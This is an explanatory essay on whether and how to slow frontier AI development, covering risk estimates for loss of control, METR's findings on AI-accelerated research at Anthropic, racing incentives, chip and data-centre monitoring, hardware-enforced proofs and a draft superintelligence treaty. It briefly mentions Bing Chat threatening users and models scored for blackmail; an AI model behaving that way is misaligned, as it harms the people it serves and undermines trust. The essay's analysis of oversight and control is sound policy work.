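They were much further apart on the risk. When asked, Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if governments did nothing. With a starting risk of 0.01%, the earlier calculation never favours delay at any plausible rate of progress. With 90%, it favours a delay of about 14 years at *r* = 0.2 and 30 years at *r* = 0.05, so Tegmark's willingness to wait 20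 years is consistent with his estimate even if safety research is slow, provided it continues.

### Does uncertainty justify waiting to regulate?

People who agree that the evidence is poor draw opposite conclusions. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard can prevent people from collecting the evidence.

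In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do it, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a sufficient one. But they consider limited understanding a reason to adopt process rules at once, and list 15, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reporting. California has since adopted several of these in SB 53.

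Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. The evidence also can't include kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

Critics are suspicious of the motives behind the 2024 article. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more evidence for decades to delay regulation, and five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. A more useful criticism is that its four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to say when policymakers have reached them.

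The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since a duty to report incidents does not commit a government to much. A conditional ban does, and neither paper specifies how much evidence would justify one. For some dangers, the evidence can arrive in time. Ball opposed SB 1047 in early 2024 because he saw no clear way for the models of the day to lead to biological weapons, but he said a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time SB 1047 was vetoed, and Ball later supported SB 53. It is hard to name a comparable warning sign for loss of control that would arrive early enough and that both sides would accept.

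### Can AI speed up safety work as much as capability work?

AI systems now do much of the research at the companies that build them, so the pace of safety research depends partly on how well AI can do it. The evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the acceleration of AI research there and interviewed about 15 staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

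*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

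Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the public with the weaker evidence. For example, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A government would need to see that analysis to decide how long a pause should last.

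Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

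These figures measure capabilities. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and only part of safety research consists of such tasks. An AI agent can try hundreds of ways to lower a model's blackmail score, and Anthropic's early results with such agents were encouraging. An agent can also write proofs for a program to check. But people still have to judge which failures to look for and whether a safety case has missed something, and they may not be able to trust an AI's answer to those questions.

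That difference could leave safety research far behind capability research, because in Tadepalli's formula the tasks that only people can do limit the speed of research. Nobody has measured the share of such tasks separately for safety and capability work, but it is probably larger for safety work.

Even a twofold gap between how much AI speeds up capability research and how much it speeds up safety research would matter. Suppose that a dangerous system is four years away at the old pace, and that safety research reduces a 10% risk exponentially at *r* = 0.2 per year. The risk at launch would be 4.5%. If AI doubles the speed of capability research and leaves safety research unchanged, the system arrives in two years with a risk of 6.7%. If AI doubles the speed of both, the risk is 4.5% again and everyone gets the benefits sooner.

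This favours a restriction that slows capability research while letting safety researchers use the best available AI, even though it is hard to police which work is for safety and which is for capabilities. How much AI speeds up safety research also affects how long a pause needs to be. Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days would lower a 10% risk only to about 9.5% at *r* = 0.2. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, the same wait would lower it to about 6.1%.

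## Could restrictions hold while companies and countries compete?

A company that paused for 90 days on its own might lose customers to a rival that kept going. Restrictions could survive this pressure if the United States and China both wanted them and could check on each other. Advanced AI needs so much specialised hardware that large violations would be hard to hide. But as of December 2026 no such agreement exists, and the international declarations that governments and companies have signed do not require anyone to slow down.

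### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

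The table gives one developer's payoff in invented units, and its rival faces the same choice. The last two columns include the risk of a catastrophe that would reduce each developer's payoff by 20. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if only one developer races and 12% if both do.

| | Rival slows | Rival races | Rival slows, with shared danger | Rival races, with shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
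| Slow down | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1.4 |

Without the danger, each side gets one unit more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

A penalty changes this if a cheat expects to lose more than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 2, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. With good inspectors, a modest penalty is enough, which matters because a large one is hard to impose on a superpower.

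Verification can also work without a penalty, if each side promises to start racing again when it catches the other cheating. Over three years, each side earns 9 if both show restraint. A side that cheats earns 4 a year until its rival finds out and 1 a year afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than two years. This fails if a shorter lead would be decisive, for example because the cheating side could build a superintelligence within a year.

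Because the danger is shared, a developer does best to slow down if its rival does, but if the rival races, racing is still less bad than slowing down alone. Two developers who both fear a loss of control would therefore hold back if they trusted each other and agreed on the size of the danger. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, restraint is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 10 times the gain from racing. At Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01%, the harm would have to be more than 10,000 times the gain.

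Companies sometimes pause alone. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its training. But a short pause after an accident sets a company back much less than one lasting years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

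### Counting chips and watching data centres

Inspectors could monitor AI chips more easily than most nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 makers. For example, only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield would let countries import such chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

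Large data centres are also easy to see. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Coloured "ghosts" around some fans showed that they were spinning, so those buildings were probably in use. They concluded that the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

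The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a probable range of 36,000 to 141,000. Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are calculating, and even the smaller site could exceed a strict limit quickly. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a training run. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per H100, Horinger could do that many in under nine hours and Colossus 2 in about 37 minutes.

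China could not easily close its chip gap with the United States by smuggling. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its chip output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. This lead gives the United States some room to slow down, but it also means the United States would give up more than China under a treaty that held both to the same limit.

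Tracking AI chips gets harder with time. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, governments that waited three years would have about 36 times as much capacity to track. However, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of capacity at that growth rate, so a register of new chips would soon cover most of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the number of unregistered chips matters more than their share, because the remaining 30% could still carry out many forbidden training runs. They propose that governments find the existing chips too.

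Inspectors then have to work out what the chips are doing. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with a secret training run. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips exchange much more data during training than when they run a model for users, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical but still allow ordinary use. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because much of the computation in that training consists of a model producing answers.

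### Chips that demand a proof

Russell proposed to the Senate that chips should enforce the rules. He thinks that policing the spread of software is essentially impossible, but that governments could control the hardware because so few companies can make it. At first, a computer would run only programs with a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, a check that many web browsers already make. Later, each program would have to come with a proof of its safety, which the hardware would check before running the program.

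The second stage relies on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. It works as follows:

1. The computer's owner states a rule, such as that a program may read only its own part of the memory.
2. The programmer attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. The computer works out from the program's instructions what the proof has to establish, then checks that it does.

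Suppose a program reads item *i* from a list of 100 items. The proof must show that *i* is always between 1 and 100 when the program reads the list. If someone changes the program so that *i* can reach 101, the proof no longer applies and the computer won't run the program. The computer's owner doesn't have to trust the programmer, and checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one.

The method works only with rules that somebody can write in mathematics. "Reads only its own memory" is such a rule, but Russell conceded to the senators that nobody knows how to write "will not take power from people". A language model could also satisfy rules like the memory one and still be dangerous. The program that runs it mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on the weights, which the program treats as data. The hardware could confirm that the program uses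 only the permitted memory, then run a model that plans a cyberattack.

The first stage avoids this problem because a signature shows only who approved the software. A chip could similarly check that a model's weights match an entry on an approved list. But a regulator would have to decide which models to approve, and the chip would enforce those decisions without improving them. Enforcement alone could still be very useful in a treaty, where much of the difficulty is ensuring that nobody runs anything the parties have agreed to ban.

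Chips already in use were not built for such checks, and Russell calls the change "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. A simpler feature would be a switch that lets regulators turn chips off in an emergency. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends this as a cheap precaution. It concedes that the switch would not solve the problem, since people might not be warned in time to use it.

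### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. The Next Web reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Anyone with a copy can now try to train the missing knowledge back in, even if a later law forbids it.

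The best public models are some months behind the leading closed ones. If that continues and a restriction takes two years to negotiate, people will already be able to download models considerably better than today's leading ones when it takes effect. The restriction could stop further progress, but anyone with enough hardware could still run those models.

Even after a model is public, enforcement could limit how widely people use it. A single server can run only a few copies of a large model, so an operation involving thousands of agents needs much more hardware. Governments could also restrict future publication, but this has little support from industry. Even Anthropic says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

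### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full agreement to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Its main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
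| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| Owning chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research on better general training methods, decentralised training or faster AI chips | Monitored or banned |

The chip rule supports the training limit. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it would be impractical to break the limit with hardware that inspectors do not watch. Countries would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips to declared sites. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

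The draft, like part of the Sanders-Casar bill, defines superintelligence by an ability to destroy humanity, which no inspector could test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only that the training took place.

The United States and China would run the agreement, each with a veto. They might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades.

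The proposed restrictions would cover research because better methods weaken any fixed limit on training. The transformer design alone saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions would also cover alternatives to deep learning if those seemed likely to produce superintelligence, partly because such methods might need too few chips for inspectors to notice.

The treaty might restrict the work of people who want a pause so they can rebuild AI on different foundations. This could include Bengio's Scientist AI once its Predictor became large. The draft allows exemptions for work that officials consider safe, but they would have to judge an unfinished design, and either government could veto their decision.

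The draft also became outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. They warned that once such models existed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which would be more invasive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such models now exist. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore need much more surveillance than the one they drafted.

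### State power and feasibility

Critics worry that such a treaty would give governments too much power. Officials would know where almost all the advanced chips were, read training code and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* adds that the treaty would also bar governments from building superintelligence, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

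These replies are convincing about the chips, since very few people keep half a million dollars' worth of them at home. They are less convincing about research, because the draft would forbid people to publish or teach prohibited methods, and Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. American law already treats some privately discovered facts about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of discovery, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Applying a similar rule to a large academic field would be much more intrusive.

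The other common objection is that countries will not agree to restrictions or will cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their website that governments restrict many technologies, from uranium enrichment to new drugs, and license hair stylists. Licensing hair stylists is a weak precedent because it doesn't require a country to give up a military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, but a discouraging one. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four built bombs. An AI treaty with the same record would be a failure if a single superintelligence could be fatal.

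The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a forbidden project. This might deter a small country, but the United States and China could hardly use force against each other over a data centre without risking a nuclear war. Each would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of restarting the race. Early detection would therefore be essential, and the treaty would be most fragile when one side thinks it is close to a decisive lead.

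### What governments and companies have agreed to

Very few of the measures that governments and companies have endorsed are binding. Amodei's plan and the Sanders-Casar bill are only proposals. The table covers other measures.

| Measure | Who is behind it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | No |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence, 2025 | A research institute | No |
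| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | António Guterres | No |
| American export controls | US government | Yes |
| China's measures on generative AI, 2023 | Chinese government | Yes, mainly on content and security |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated 2025 | Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies | No |

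*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggested in a comment on the letter that companies start designing these tools without waiting for the government. The signatures make it harder to argue that only outsiders want a way to slow down, but every signatory's employer remained free to continue without slowing down.

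Many governments are willing to endorse general principles. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries called in September for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign that appeal, but launched its own Paris Call on 9 November. The other countries that signed the Paris Call were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Ten companies also signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

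The signatories of the Paris Call promised mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA called the agreement too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a binding version would not have covered the two most important countries. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight, though he cannot compel them to do so.

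President Trump has made American restraint depend on China. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind. A verified agreement that also restrains China could meet that condition, but Trump's general opposition to strict regulation makes one look unlikely for now.

China already requires companies to register many public chatbots and similar services, and to pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. This gives Chinese officials more control over releases than American states have, but the assessment is not designed to test whether people could lose control of a model. The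 Safety Governance Framework lists loss of control as a risk, but the framework is only guidance. In 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess their models' safety before release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to also require plans that specify what a developer will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

The United States has also shown that it can restrict a model without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The restrictions bound two leading companies while foreign competitors carried on. But they lasted only weeks and limited access to finished models, so they are weak evidence that the government could sustain a long halt to training.
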